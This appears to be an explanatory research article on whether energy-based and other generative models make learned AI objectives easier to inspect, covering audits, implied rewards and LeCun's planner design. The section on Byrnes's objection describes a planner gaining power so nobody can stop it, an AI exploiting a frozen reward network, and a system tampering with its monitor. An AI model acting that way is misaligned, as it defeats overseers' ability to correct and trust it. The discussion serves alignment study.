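# Whether energy-based and other generative models make learned objectives easier to inspect

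## What a learned objective is, and how four kinds of model represent one

Generative models produce new text, images, plans or other outputs after training on examples. Engineers choose a criterion, such as predicting the next word correctly, rather than writing rules for the model's behaviour. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, until the model does well on that criterion. What the trained model favours can still differ from what its makers intended, and AI safety researchers would like to detect the difference before the model is put into use. An energy-based model gives each complete output a single number, its energy, which is lower for outputs that fit better. Some of these researchers think this number makes a model's objective easier to inspect than a language model's word-by-word predictions do.

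Whether the view is right depends partly on what "objective" means, and researchers use the word in at least three senses.

### Three senses of "objective"

The training objective is the loss or reward that people use to train a model. The finished model need not contain a copy of it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimised to do from what it optimises for, if it optimises for anything.

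"Objective" can also mean a number that the trained model itself computes and uses to choose among outputs. Hubinger and colleagues use the word "optimiser" only for a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on a criterion explicitly represented inside it. They call that criterion the mesa-objective. Many trained networks may not have one. An image classifier, for example, makes few errors because training selected for few errors, and it generally does not search for anything itself.

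In the loosest sense, a system's objective is whatever goal best explains its behaviour. Formally, it is the reward function that perfect inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring rewards from observed choices, would recover. This definition is so broad that, as Hubinger and colleagues remark, even a bottle cap has an objective, since it succeeds perfectly at behaving like a bottle cap.

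Their maze example shows how the senses of "objective" can differ. Trainers reward an agent for reaching a door, and every door in training is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things then make the same moves and earn the same reward. They behave differently only in a new maze that has blue doors and red objects that are not doors. If the agent does compute a criterion of its own, inspection is attractive because someone who could read that criterion would not need the new maze. The term "learned objective" means what the trained model itself scores highly or steers towards, whether or not that matches the training objective.

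Behaviour alone is a weak guide to a learned objective. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) note that there is no established method for attributing goals to agents, and one of their experiments suggests why. They had a language model walk through small text-based mazes to a goal square, and in some mazes they placed a key that opened nothing. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of its runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves went towards it. This could be a goal of collecting keys, a habit from training text in which keys matter, or a mistake. An agent can also fail at a goal because it lacks the ability to achieve it, or behave well because doing so happens to serve a different goal. Inverse reinforcement learning can identify a goal in principle, but only if the agent acts optimally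 and generalises perfectly, and the observer is free to design its environments. Arghal and colleagues think these assumptions are unlikely to hold for language models.

It is hard even to list candidate objectives for a language model. An observer of animals can start from feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating, but *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that nobody has a comparable list for language models. The obvious candidate, "reduce training loss", is so abstract that there is little reason to expect it to work as a drive.

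### Reading out, auditing and editing

A read-out is a usable statement or function of the learned objective, obtained from the model. It might be a sentence, such as "avoids lawns", or a formula that ranks outputs as the model does. A good read-out predicts the model's behaviour in cases not used to produce it. It should also be causal, meaning that changing what was read in the model should change what the model does.

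Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) ran both tests in a narrow setting in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*. They gave a coding model several small tasks to program in order and found 122 attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) whose combined output carries the next task. When they fed this output into a separate run of the same model, the model described the coming operation in words. Three tokens before the relevant code began, the description was right about nine times out of ten. When they inserted the same output into a program in another language, the model usually carried out the operation there, with different code. The goals in this experiment came from the prompt, so the read-out captured a temporary instruction rather than a learned objective, but the two tests also apply to learned objectives.

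An audit is an investigation of whether a model has an objective that its developers did not intend. Success is easiest to define when someone already knows the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and not to disclose it. An AI agent questions a model and submits ten guesses, a generous number, and the audit succeeds if any guess matches the planted behaviour. A real audit must also be able to conclude that nothing is wrong, which *AuditBench* cannot test because every model in it has a hidden behaviour.

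An edit is a deliberate change to the learned objective. It succeeds if the model's preference changes both in situations the editor tried and in ones they didn't, while the rest of the model's behaviour stays the same. A correct read-out may not help with editing, because someone can know that a model avoids lawns without knowing which weights to alter.

### Three plans and four kinds of model

Suppose a delivery robot has three candidate plans. Plan A keeps to the path and travels by day, plan B crosses a lawn by day, and plan C keeps to the path but travels at night. Their energies are 0, 1 and 2.

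An energy-based model consists of a function E(x) that gives any complete configuration x such a number. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, define the matching probability as

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z,

where Z, the partition function, is the sum of exp(−E(x)) over all configurations. With only three plans Z is easy to compute: 1 + 0.368 + 0.135 = 1.503.

| Plan | Energy | exp(−energy) | Probability |
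|---|---|---|---|
| A: path, day | 0 | 1.000 | 0.67 |
| B: lawn, day | 1 | 0.368 | 0.24 |
| C: path, night | 2 | 0.135 | 0.09 |

For longer outputs, the sum becomes impractical to compute. In a draft blog post, *Why Energy-Based Models?*, Miranda (2026) compares the computation needed for text. A language model normalises over its vocabulary once per token, whereas an energy-based model of whole sequences would have to normalise over every possible sequence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and texts of 100 tokens, the language model sums five million terms in total, and the energy-based model would have to sum roughly 10 to the power of 470.

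Comparing the probabilities of two plans doesn't require Z. Plan A is about 2.7 times as likely as plan B whatever other plans exist, because Z cancels when one probability is divided by the other. But energies have no natural zero, so adding 5 to all three leaves every probability the same. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) notes that Z also changes whenever training updates the parameters. If plan C's energy falls from 2 to 1 between two versions of a model, the newer version may favour night travel more, or all the energies may have dropped together. An auditor can therefore learn only from the energy gaps between plans within one version.

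A Boltzmann machine is an energy-based model with a fixed and very simple formula. Its units are on (1) or off (0), each unit has a bias b, each pair of units has a weight w, and the energy is

E(x) = −Σ bᵢxᵢ − Σ wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ,

where the second sum runs over pairs. Let one unit stand for "crosses the lawn" and another for "travels at night". Biases of −1 and −2 and a weight of −10 reproduce the energies 0, 1 and 2, and they give 13 to the remaining combination, crossing the lawn at night. A person can now see something of where the scores come from: the lawn costs 1, night costs 2, and the two together cost a further 10.

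Even this reading depends on how the units are coded. Many researchers use −1 and +1 instead. In that code, the same machine has biases of −3 and −3.5 and a weight of −2.5. The gaps between plans are unchanged, but the biases now make the lawn and the night look almost equally bad. Weights also need not represent causes. *Inverse statistical problems* (Nguyen, Zecchina and Berg, 2017) reviews work that fitted a model of this form to the firing of 40 neurons in a salamander's retina. The weights there describe statistical dependence between neurons, not physical connections. Boltzmann machines can also have hidden units, which correspond to nothing in the data, and a weight between two of those has no obvious meaning.

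Diffusion models, the basis of many image generators, learn to remove noise. Training adds random noise of many strengths to the examples, and a network learns to predict that noise. When rescaled, the prediction is the score, which is the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the input. At each point, the score points in the direction in which probability rises fastest.

The robot's plans can be represented as points on a plane, with A at (0, 0), B at (1, 0) and C at (0, 1), where the first coordinate stands for the lawn and the second for night. For noise of standard deviation σ, the score at a point x is (m − x)/σ², where m is the average of the clean plans that could have produced x. With σ = 1, the score at plan B is about (−0.64, 0.05), which points away from the lawn. With σ = 0.2, the scores at all three plans have lengths below 0.001, because each plan sits at its own small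 peak, where the slope is almost zero, so the scores at the plans no longer show which peak is highest.

Adding up the arrows along a route from A to B would recover the gap of 1 if the arrows are the slopes of a single landscape. A network that outputs arrows directly is not guaranteed to meet this condition, as Dai and Du point out. When it doesn't, different routes give different totals. Engineers can instead build a diffusion model that computes a scalar energy and differentiates it. This takes more computation, and so far the samples have been about as good, but not better.

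An autoregressive transformer, the usual design of a large language model, builds its output one token at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. Each plan here is two tokens, the route and then the time. The model gives 0.76 to "path" and 0.24 to "lawn". After "path" it gives 0.88 to "day" and 0.12 to "night", and after "lawn" it gives nearly everything to "day". Multiplying the two tokens' probabilities gives 0.67 for the path by day, 0.24 for the lawn by day and 0.09 for the path by night. The negative logarithms are 0.41, 1.41 and 2.41, which are the original energies plus the constant log Z.

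So a language model also assigns an explicit score to a whole output, and that score is already normalised, unlike the score from a general energy-based model. This is an objection to the claim that energy-based models are easier to inspect because they score complete outputs.

The transformer has no single function from which all its numbers derive. The 0.76 for "path" combines plans A and C, because each next-token probability sums over everything that might follow. Dai and Du describe the network as approximating each of these sums separately, so that in general nobody can recover the parameters of an underlying energy from it. A simple energy with a few pairwise terms, like that of the Boltzmann machine above, becomes a complicated function of the preceding text, and that function depends on the order of writing. If the time had come first, the model would have given 0.91 to "day" and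 then 0.73 to "path" for the same preferences.

### Why a visible number is not yet an explanation

Of the four families, only the Boltzmann machine restricts the internal structure of the energy function. Miranda observes that in energy-based models generally, E(x) can be any neural network, from a two-layer network to a full transformer. An inspector who learns that plan B has energy 1 therefore doesn't know why it got that score. The network may be responding to lawns or to the colour green, as the agent in the maze might respond to red. The inspector can conveniently test this by scoring a plan that crosses a brown lawn, but this is still an experiment on behaviour, with a number as the output instead of an action. To find out how the network computes the number, the inspector has to make sense of its weights, which is no easier than in any other network of that size.

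The number may also measure the wrong thing. In a model trained on records of past deliveries, low energy means "typical of the records". Night travel may add 2 to the energy because it is a bad idea, or because the depot closed at six and so few night trips were recorded. For models of action, Dai and Du compare methods that learn a reward from expert demonstrations with methods that learn the expert's policy, a rule for choosing actions, directly as an energy. If the expert acts optimally in the sense the second kind of method assumes, an action's energy includes its expected consequences. The action can then have low energy because it is rewarding in itself or because it is expected to lead to reward later, and separating the two takes further calculation.

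The energy alone does not always determine the model's behaviour. Because Z is intractable, engineers train many energy-based models with short random searches that start at the data or at noise. Searches that start at the data seldom reach distant regions, so training can leave false minima there. When searches start from noise and stop early, the energy need not define an accurate density. It still yields good samples, but only with the short search used in training, so inspecting such a model means examining the search as well as the energy.

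### Specified and learned energies

A specified energy is a cost that people write by hand, while a learned energy is one that a network computes with weights fitted to data. Miranda's example of a specified energy is the core of Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, which in effect gives zero energy to a valid proof and infinite energy to an invalid one. The same rule can be either specified or learned. For the puzzle of placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another, a programmer can write a penalty for any row that does not hold exactly one queen. Dai and Du describe work that instead trains a network to give low energy to valid rows and high energy to invalid ones. Unlike the written penalty, which is right about every row, the network may be wrong about some, and people have to discover which rows it penalises because they can't read this from a written rule.

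Practical systems often add learned and specified terms together. Dai and Du describe robot planning in which the total energy is the sum of terms for physics, habits of movement, costs and the goal. Engineers can train or specify each term separately. The architecture that Yann LeCun proposed in 2022 also combines fixed and trainable costs. Claims that such a system is transparent therefore need to be checked for each term.

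Suppose the robot's engineers wrote the lawn penalty of 1 themselves, and the night cost of 2 came from a network trained on past deliveries. The engineers can read and edit the lawn penalty in their own code. If they delete that line, plan B's energy drops to 0 and its probability rises from 0.24 to 0.47. This is a good reason to build systems out of written parts, but it is not evidence that learned objectives are easy to read, because the night cost has no such line. The written and learned parts can also be less separate than the formula suggests. Separately trained energies have no common scale, so a written penalty of 1 has little effect beside a learned term whose values run into the hundreds. And if the drivers in the delivery records kept off the grass, the network may have learned a lawn cost of its own, and the robot would keep avoiding lawns after the engineers deleted theirs.

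## What advocates of energy-based and generative designs claim

The best-known advocate of energy-based models is Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. In *A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning*, LeCun, Chopra and colleagues (2006) argued that these models give designers a wider choice of functions and training methods because they don't require computing the partition function. This original case for the models was not about inspection. The tutorial distinguishes the energy, which the model minimises to produce an answer, from the loss, which people minimise to train the model.

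LeCun and colleagues point out that a system that only has to make a decision, such as a robot steering round an obstacle, must give the right answer the lowest energy, but its other energies can take any higher values. Training a model to rank every answer correctly is harder. This is a problem for inspection, because the other energies can mislead. If engineers train the delivery robot only to choose plan A, which keeps to the path by day, energies of 0, 1 and 2 for plans A, B and C meet that goal no better than 0, 40 and 3. An auditor who saw the second set would think that the robot avoids lawns far more strongly than night travel, although nothing in training made those two numbers meaningful.

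### A planner that minimises explicit costs

Safety came into the argument later, with a design for machines that act by planning. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes the following loop. A perception module turns sensor readings into an estimate of the current state, s[0]. An actor module proposes a sequence of actions, and a trained world model predicts the state that each action would lead to:

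s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]).

A cost module assigns an energy to each predicted state, and the sum is the energy of the whole plan. Every module is differentiable, so the actor can compute how a small change to each action would alter the total, and it adjusts the plan until the total stops falling. The machine carries out the first action, observes the result and plans again. Control engineers have long used this kind of loop, which they call model-predictive control.

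The cost module adds up two groups of terms:

C(s) = Σ uᵢ ICᵢ(s) + Σ vⱼ TCⱼ(s).

The IC terms are the intrinsic cost, which engineers write by hand and training cannot change. For a robot, they might penalize collision forces or a low battery. The TC terms are the critic, a trained network that predicts intrinsic costs further ahead than the planner can practically simulate. The system stores past states with the intrinsic cost it recorded some time after each one, and trains the critic to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and the recorded costs.

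In his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) called the hand-written safety terms guardrail objectives and applied them to every state in a plan, alongside a task objective that measures the distance from the goal. He wanted systems to be controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning", and he called autoregressive language models uncontrollable. One of his reasons was that if each token has a chance e of taking an answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. For e = 0.01 and n = 500, that is less than 1 per cent. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that a model never recovers from one, but language models that check and revise their work do recover. The argument is also about reliability, so even if it held, it would not show that a planner's objective is easier to read.

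LeCun's current case is mostly about capability. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview in the journal *Dædalus*, he argues that an intelligent system should search for actions that lead to a specified target state, whereas a pure language model produces tokens without searching. He grants that a language model does a primitive kind of search when it generates many candidates and a second network chooses among them. He also calls the energy-based view the only way to interpret what happens in the models he now works on, meaning that training should produce low energy near the data and higher energy elsewhere. This describes successful training but doesn't show what a particular trained model prefers.

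### Where learning enters the written cost

The guardrails are specified energies that the engineers who write them can read, but the machine's behaviour also depends on other modules. In the 2022 design, a configurator module sets the weights uᵢ and vⱼ to suit the task. If it gives a lawn penalty of 1 a weight of 0.1, the penalty adds only 0.1 to the total energy, though its code is unchanged. The penalty also takes its input from a trained perception module, and it stays at zero if that module represents a dry brown lawn as a path.

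Planning is slow, so LeCun also proposes training a fast policy network to imitate the planner's choices. This network maps states directly to actions without computing the cost. Someone who has read every cost term would still have to test whether the network's actions reflect those terms.

The critic's forecast can determine the robot's action even when the written cost terms are intact. Suppose the robot can either cross a lawn now, at a written cost of 1, or take a long path with no written cost in any state it simulates. If the critic forecasts a cost of 2 at the end of the path, the robot crosses the lawn. It helps an inspector that the critic is a separate network with a known function. The inspector can also compare the critic's forecasts with the costs the robot later records, but only for routes the robot has taken.

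LeCun suggests that part of the critic could be learned from expert teachers through inverse reinforcement learning. That part might have no written cost to forecast, which would make it a learned objective in the full sense. He writes that his loop differs from classical control in that "the world model and the cost function are learned". Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) lists how to train the critic and how to build the configurator among the design's open questions.

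### Byrnes's objection and a reply

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks the design leaves the main problem unsolved. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), he mostly criticises the intrinsic cost, the part that people are supposed to write by hand. LeCun's examples of intrinsic costs include hunger, pain and curiosity. If hunger means a low battery, a capable planner that minimises it will find lower costs in plans where nobody can stop it recharging. Byrnes argues that many goals similarly favour gaining power and resources, a tendency researchers call instrumental convergence. If he is right, people could fully understand a written cost and still fail to foresee the plans that minimise it.

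LeCun also suggests social terms, such as low energy when nearby people are joyful. Byrnes says that nobody knows how to write such a term. He guesses that engineers might ask people to rate video frames on questions such as whether a human is in pain, train a network to predict the ratings, freeze its weights and install it as part of the intrinsic cost. The term would then be fixed, but it would still be a learned energy, and freezing the weights would not make it easier to inspect.

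The machine would then rely on two networks in unfamiliar situations. The frozen network would have to rate scenes unlike those that people rated, and the critic would have to predict the costs of plans that nobody has tried. Planning makes both tasks harder, because a search for low energy also finds inputs that a network mistakenly gives low energy. In one of Byrnes's examples, an AI discovers that films of happy people with certain odd textures get extremely good ratings from the frozen network, so it keeps making and watching them. When the critic is wrong, the system cannot distinguish a plan that exploits the error from a brilliant solution.

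Roman Leventov's reply, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), proposes adding a module that records how much the social terms and the self-interested terms usually contribute to plans in each context. If the self-interested terms dominate a plan to an unusual degree, the module makes the system plan again. Leventov concedes that the module could fail or that the system could tamper with it. He also suggests training parts of the critic to judge whether plans meet human standards in fields such as ethics and physics. Byrnes answered that he would have no idea what code to write for this, even if only one person's opinions counted.

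Because the terms are separate numbers, Leventov's monitor can identify which of them made a plan attractive, which would not be possible with a single undivided energy. But the monitor is reliable only if the terms measure what their names suggest. If the joy term responds to odd textures, the monitor will rate a plan to make strange films as unusually sociable.

### Kona and the claim of proof

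Logical Intelligence, a San Francisco startup, makes the boldest commercial claims. It appointed LeCun to its board in January 2026, according to Briefly's *A Yann LeCun-Linked Startup Charts a New Path to AGI*. On its product page, *Kona 1.0*, the company says that its energy-based model, Kona, "replaces trust with proof" and makes certification and audit possible. These are a vendor's statements, and the company is referring to a layer that decides which actions software may take when it controls machinery or money, not to an audit of Kona's own objective.

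The company's evidence for its claims about proof comes mainly from another product, Aleph, an agent that coordinates language models, Kona and other tools. In a press release that SpaceDaily carried in January 2026, the company offered Aleph for writing code with machine-checkable proofs and described the Kona platform as forthcoming. The certainty of such a proof comes from the checker, which applies rules that people wrote, so a language model's proof would be just as certain if it passed the same check.

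Kona's own energy is learned. Logical Intelligence says in *Energy-Based Models for Reasoning, LLMs for the Interface* (2026) that the model scores both partial and complete chains of reasoning, so it can predict which step is broken and repair it. These scores would be useful for inspection if they were accurate, but the company gives no figures for how often the energy identifies the right step. The chains are also sequences of vectors rather than words, so a person cannot read them directly.

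Logical Intelligence's main public evidence is a Sudoku demonstration. About a week into it, *What Sudoku Reveals About AI Reasoning Architectures* (2026) reported that Kona had solved 96.2 per cent of hard puzzles, in an average of 313 milliseconds. Leading language models solved 2 per cent overall, and the best of them, GPT-5.2, solved 6.9 per cent. The company had disabled code execution, so the language models could not write programs to solve the puzzles. It had also trained Kona, but not the language models, on Sudoku, though without using solved puzzles. The company presents the result as a comparison of architectures, but the difference in training makes it hard to say how much of the gap is due to architecture.

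The solve rate also isn't enough to tell whether Kona learned the right objective. In the 3.8 per cent of puzzles that it failed, Kona may have given low energy to an invalid grid, which would mean that it had learned the rules wrongly. Or its energy may have been right and its search may have stopped too early. Outsiders can enter their own puzzles in Logical Intelligence's live demonstration, *KONA 1.0 EBM*, but they can check only Kona's answers, not the energies it assigns. No technical paper on Kona appears to be public. It is also unclear whether Kona was given the rules of Sudoku or learned them. The news story about LeCun's appointment describes such models as taking in the rules, while the company says that Kona learns them. Academic groups have published energy-based puzzle solvers in enough detail for others to test, and those solvers are better evidence about learned energies.

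### Preferences as prior beliefs

Active inference is a theory of perception and action that grew out of Karl Friston's work in neuroscience. It also makes preferences explicit, but it encodes them in the agent's generative model as prior beliefs about what the agent will observe. This model is a joint probability distribution over the hidden states of the world and the observations they cause. The agent chooses the plan with the lowest expected free energy, which is the sum of risk and ambiguity. Risk measures how far the predicted outcomes depart from the preferred ones, and ambiguity measures how uninformative the outcomes would be about the state of the world.

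In the simplest models, the preferences are a list of numbers called C. Suppose the delivery robot's C gives a probability of 0.9 to being on a path and 0.1 to being on a lawn. A plan that is certain to stay on the path has a risk of −ln 0.9, or about 0.1, and one that is certain to cross the lawn has a risk of −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. The prior belief works like an energy that is about 2.2 higher for the lawn than for the path. Other lists hold the robot's habits and its beliefs about what each action leads to. An inspector can look up whether the robot avoids lawns because it disprefers them, habitually takes another route, or expects to get stuck. A single energy for each action would combine these reasons in one number.

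Albarracin, Hipólito and colleagues (2023) write in *Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference* that committing to an explicit generative model "dissolves the explainability problem", because people have direct access to the agent's beliefs, and that the contribution of each labelled factor can be read off the model's structure. All were affiliated with VERSES, a company that develops active-inference systems. Their paper proposes an architecture and reports no experiments, though it cites an earlier model that could report its own emotional states. *Active Inference* (2026) restates the claim on similar grounds.

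People chose the labels in C. Engineers could fit its numbers to delivery records, and the learned objective would still be readable because "lawn" and "path" would keep their names. This best case for explicit generative models requires a short list of outcomes that someone named in advance. If a network instead learned its own categories from camera images, C might contain a large number for category 417, and nobody would know what that category represented. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024), a paper from the active-inference tradition, treats the choice of a generative model that produces aligned behaviour as an open problem.

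Albarracin and colleagues also suggest that a large language model could translate the agent's internal states into ordinary language. Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) found in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* that such explanations were often fluent but wrong, while the agent's belief remained readable, so an inspector would do better to read the numbers that represent the belief.

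### Which claims concern learned energies

| Claim | Energy it concerns | Published support |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed guardrails keep a planner safe (LeCun) | Specified | Position paper and lecture, no experiment |
| A critic can forecast long-term costs (LeCun) | Learned | Training method, no test on unfamiliar plans |
| Kona replaces trust with proof (Logical Intelligence) | Specified, where a checker's written rules supply the proof | Product page, and Aleph's checkable proofs |
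| Kona's energy locates the broken step (Logical Intelligence) | Learned | Company post and Sudoku solve rates |
| People can read an agent's preferences off its model (Albarracin and colleagues) | Specified, where people wrote the model and its labels | Proposal, no experiment |

The promises of safety, proof and full explanation mostly depend on something people wrote, whether a guardrail, a proof checker's rules or a labelled model. The claims about learned energies are more modest, mostly that a network will forecast or score well. Only one claimed ability, locating a broken step with Kona's energy, would make a learned objective easier to inspect, and Logical Intelligence has not published the measurements needed to judge it.

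## What mathematics says can be recovered

In the delivery robot example, a language model's next-token probabilities gave the same energies for complete plans as the energy-based model, apart from a constant. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) proved in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* that, in general, both kinds of model can express the same distributions over texts of limited length, and that a formula converts each into the other. The resulting energy still leaves much of a model's objective undetermined, because many different rewards lead to the same probabilities.

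### Converting one kind of model into the other

Blondel and colleagues use scores, which are negative energies, so higher is better. They write the score of a text as a sum of rewards r(s, y), one per token, where s is the prompt and the text so far, and y is the next token. Any score fits this form, because a score that doesn't split up naturally can be assigned entirely to the last token.

A language model works with logits. The logit q(s, y) is the number that the network outputs for token y after text s, and the model picks y with probability proportional to exp(q(s, y)). The conversion sets

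q(s, y) = r(s, y) + V(s + y),

where s + y is the text with the new token added, and V is the value of all possible continuations:

V(s) = log Σ exp(q(s, y′)), summed over every possible next token y′.

A token that ends the text has no continuation, so its logit equals its reward. Calculating the other logits from rewards starts at these final tokens and works backwards to the prompt. Subtraction converts logits back to rewards: r(s, y) = q(s, y) − V(s + y).

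Suppose that texts have exactly two letters, each "a" or "b", with these scores:

| Text | Score | exp(score) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 2 | 7.39 | 0.53 |
| ab | 0 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| ba | 1 | 2.72 | 0.20 |
| bb | 1 | 2.72 | 0.20 |

If the second letter receives the whole score and the first receives none, the continuation value is log(e² + e⁰) = 2.13 after "a" and log(e¹ + e¹) = 1.69 after "b". These values are the logits of the first letter, so "a" comes first with probability 0.61. The average score is 1 after either letter, but the exponential gives extra weight to the highest-scoring text, which starts with "a".

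A logit combines a token's own reward with the value of everything that might follow. An inspector who looked only at the first prediction might therefore conclude that the model is rewarded for opening with "a", although nothing rewards the first letter itself. Blondel and colleagues call this a dual task, since the network has to estimate the value of later tokens using only the earlier ones.

Reinforcement learning researchers know the formula as the soft Bellman equation. Blondel and colleagues derived it from the chain rule of probability, which splits the probability of a text into a product of next-token probabilities. The value of the empty text in the example, log(e^2.13 + e^1.69) = 2.63, is also the logarithm of the partition function.

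The equivalence also covers training. If the energy model and the language model could each represent any function, fitting both to the same texts by maximum likelihood would give the same distribution. Blondel and colleagues tested this on artificial languages small enough to compute the partition function exactly. They trained a transformer that sees the whole text at once as the energy model and an ordinary left-to-right transformer as the language model. The two reached the same loss and stayed close to each other throughout training.

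Larger networks only approximate the functions in the theorem, and small errors can add up. For texts of at most T tokens, Blondel and colleagues show that the divergence between the two models' distributions is at most 2T times the largest error in any logit. If every logit is within 0.01 of its correct value, the bound for 100 tokens is 2, so the models' probabilities for a text could differ by a factor of about 7 on average. The actual gap may be much smaller.

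Turning logits into an energy takes computation proportional to the vocabulary size times the length of the text, and this is the only conversion people need to inspect a language model. The reverse conversion, from an energy to logits, requires the same impractical sum over whole texts as the partition function.

### The reward implied by fine-tuning

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually fine-tune it to give responses that earn a high reward r(x, y), where x is the prompt and y is the whole response. They also penalise it for drifting away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage. The training objective is

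average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π and π_ref are the response probabilities of the new model and the reference model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the new model's responses, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible π is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is a partition function for prompt x. This is an energy-based model, of the type that Dai and Du call residual: a base distribution multiplied by an exponential correction. As Tan and Hong (2025) point out in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, this form follows from the training objective itself and does not depend on the algorithm that developers use to maximise it.

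Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x).

The reward is therefore β times the log-ratio, plus a constant that is the same for every response to a given prompt. Suppose the delivery robot's reference model gives plans A, B and C the probabilities from the earlier example, and engineers fine-tune it with β = 1 and a reward of −2 for crossing the lawn.

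| Plan | Reference model | Reward | Fine-tuned model | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: path, day | 0.665 | 0 | 0.844 | 0.24 |
| B: lawn, day | 0.245 | −2 | 0.042 | −1.76 |
| C: path, night | 0.090 | 0 | 0.114 | 0.24 |

An inspector who had the two models but not the reward could find the penalty of 2 for the lawn by subtracting the log-ratios.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) builds a training method on this rearrangement. People compare two responses, y₁ and y₂, to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of such judgements, gives the probability that they prefer y₁ as 1/(1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)), where r₁ and r₂ are the responses' rewards. When the log-ratio formula replaces each reward, the term with Z(x) cancels, leaving only the probabilities of the two language models. Developers can then train the language model directly on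 the comparisons, without first training a separate reward model. Afterwards the log-ratio serves as the reward, and investigators also use it in audits to find out what fine-tuning has changed.

The log-ratio captures only the difference between the two models. In the table, plan C has the same log-ratio as plan A, yet the fine-tuned robot rarely travels at night because the reference model already avoided it. If a model had an unwanted preference before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning did not change it, the log-ratio would not reveal it. The fine-tuned model's log-probabilities include the older preference, but they also include everything else that makes a response likely, such as common wording.

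A log-ratio means little by itself. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) showed in *From r to Q* that its average over the reference model's responses is negative whenever the two models differ. Developers often train the reference model on the responses that people preferred. Direct preference optimisation then has to lower the average probability of those responses, even while their probability relative to the rejected ones grows. An auditor who found a log-ratio of −3 for a response would have to compare it with other responses to the same prompt before concluding that the model had learned to avoid it.

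Fine-tuning may also stop short of the optimum. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that the derivation assumes the language model is flexible enough to take any form. The log-ratio remains useful when that assumption fails.

Suppose training ends while plan B still has a probability of 0.10, and plans A and C share the rest in their old proportions. The log-ratios then imply a lawn penalty of about 1.07. This correctly describes what the robot learned, but not the training objective, which had a penalty of 2.

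The formula yields some reward for any model. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) conclude that a language model is always optimal for some reward over tokens, though that reward may be irregular. So the existence of an implied reward is no evidence that the network represents a goal and searches for ways to achieve it. Like the bottle cap's objective, the implied reward exists by definition. It is informative only if it is simple or if it predicts behaviour it was not computed from.

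Rafailov and colleagues also examined the implied reward of a 2.8-billion-parameter model they had trained to summarise Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary and the level of the position. The tokens with the errors stood out in the token-by-token log-ratios, although people had compared only whole summaries. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how reliably the log-ratios reveal errors.

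In a second test they made the model search for more probable summaries, which by their theory amounts to searching for a higher implied reward while staying close to the reference model. Keeping five candidates at a time raised by 10 to 15 per cent the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to the reference ones. With more candidates, the summaries became much longer and the rate fell. The harder search had apparently exposed a bias towards length in the implied reward that the preference data were not meant to teach.

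### What the probabilities leave open

Adding the same number to every logit at one point in a text changes no probability, because only the differences between logits matter. It does change the rewards that the conversion produces. If c(s) is the number added after text s, then the reward for a token that leads from s to s′ becomes

r(s, y) + c(s) − c(s′).

Over a whole text, these additions cancel in pairs, leaving only the one at the prompt. The total score therefore changes by the same amount for every response to that prompt, while the rewards for individual tokens can change almost arbitrarily. Reinforcement learning researchers call this potential shaping.

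Three sets of rewards for the two-letter model illustrate the problem. The first puts the whole score on the second letter. The second comes from adding 1 to both logits after "a". The third uses the log-probabilities as logits.

| Rewards | First "a" | Then "a" | Then "b" | First "b" | Then either letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the last letter | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 added after "a" | −1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
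| Log-probabilities | −0.50 | −0.13 | −2.13 | −0.93 | −0.69 |

All three rows describe the same behaviour, although opening with "a" is neutral in the first, worse than opening with "b" in the second and better in the third. The totals differ between rows only by a constant, so "aa" is always 2 above "ab" and 1 above "ba". Claims about the gap between two complete texts therefore don't depend on a convention, unlike claims about the reward for a single token.

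The log-ratios in the Reddit example depend on such a convention. They credit a token for making a good ending more likely, so they don't separate immediate reward from later reward. The same is true of the energies of an expert's actions.

Comparing complete outputs can sometimes separate the two. Suppose the delivery robot often picks up a spare battery. The reward for the pick-up is a matter of convention, but an inspector can compare two complete trips that differ only in whether the robot carries a battery it never uses. If the trip with the battery scores higher, the robot's preference for the battery does not depend on its being useful on that trip. Habit could still explain the gap, as it could with the useless keys in the maze experiment.

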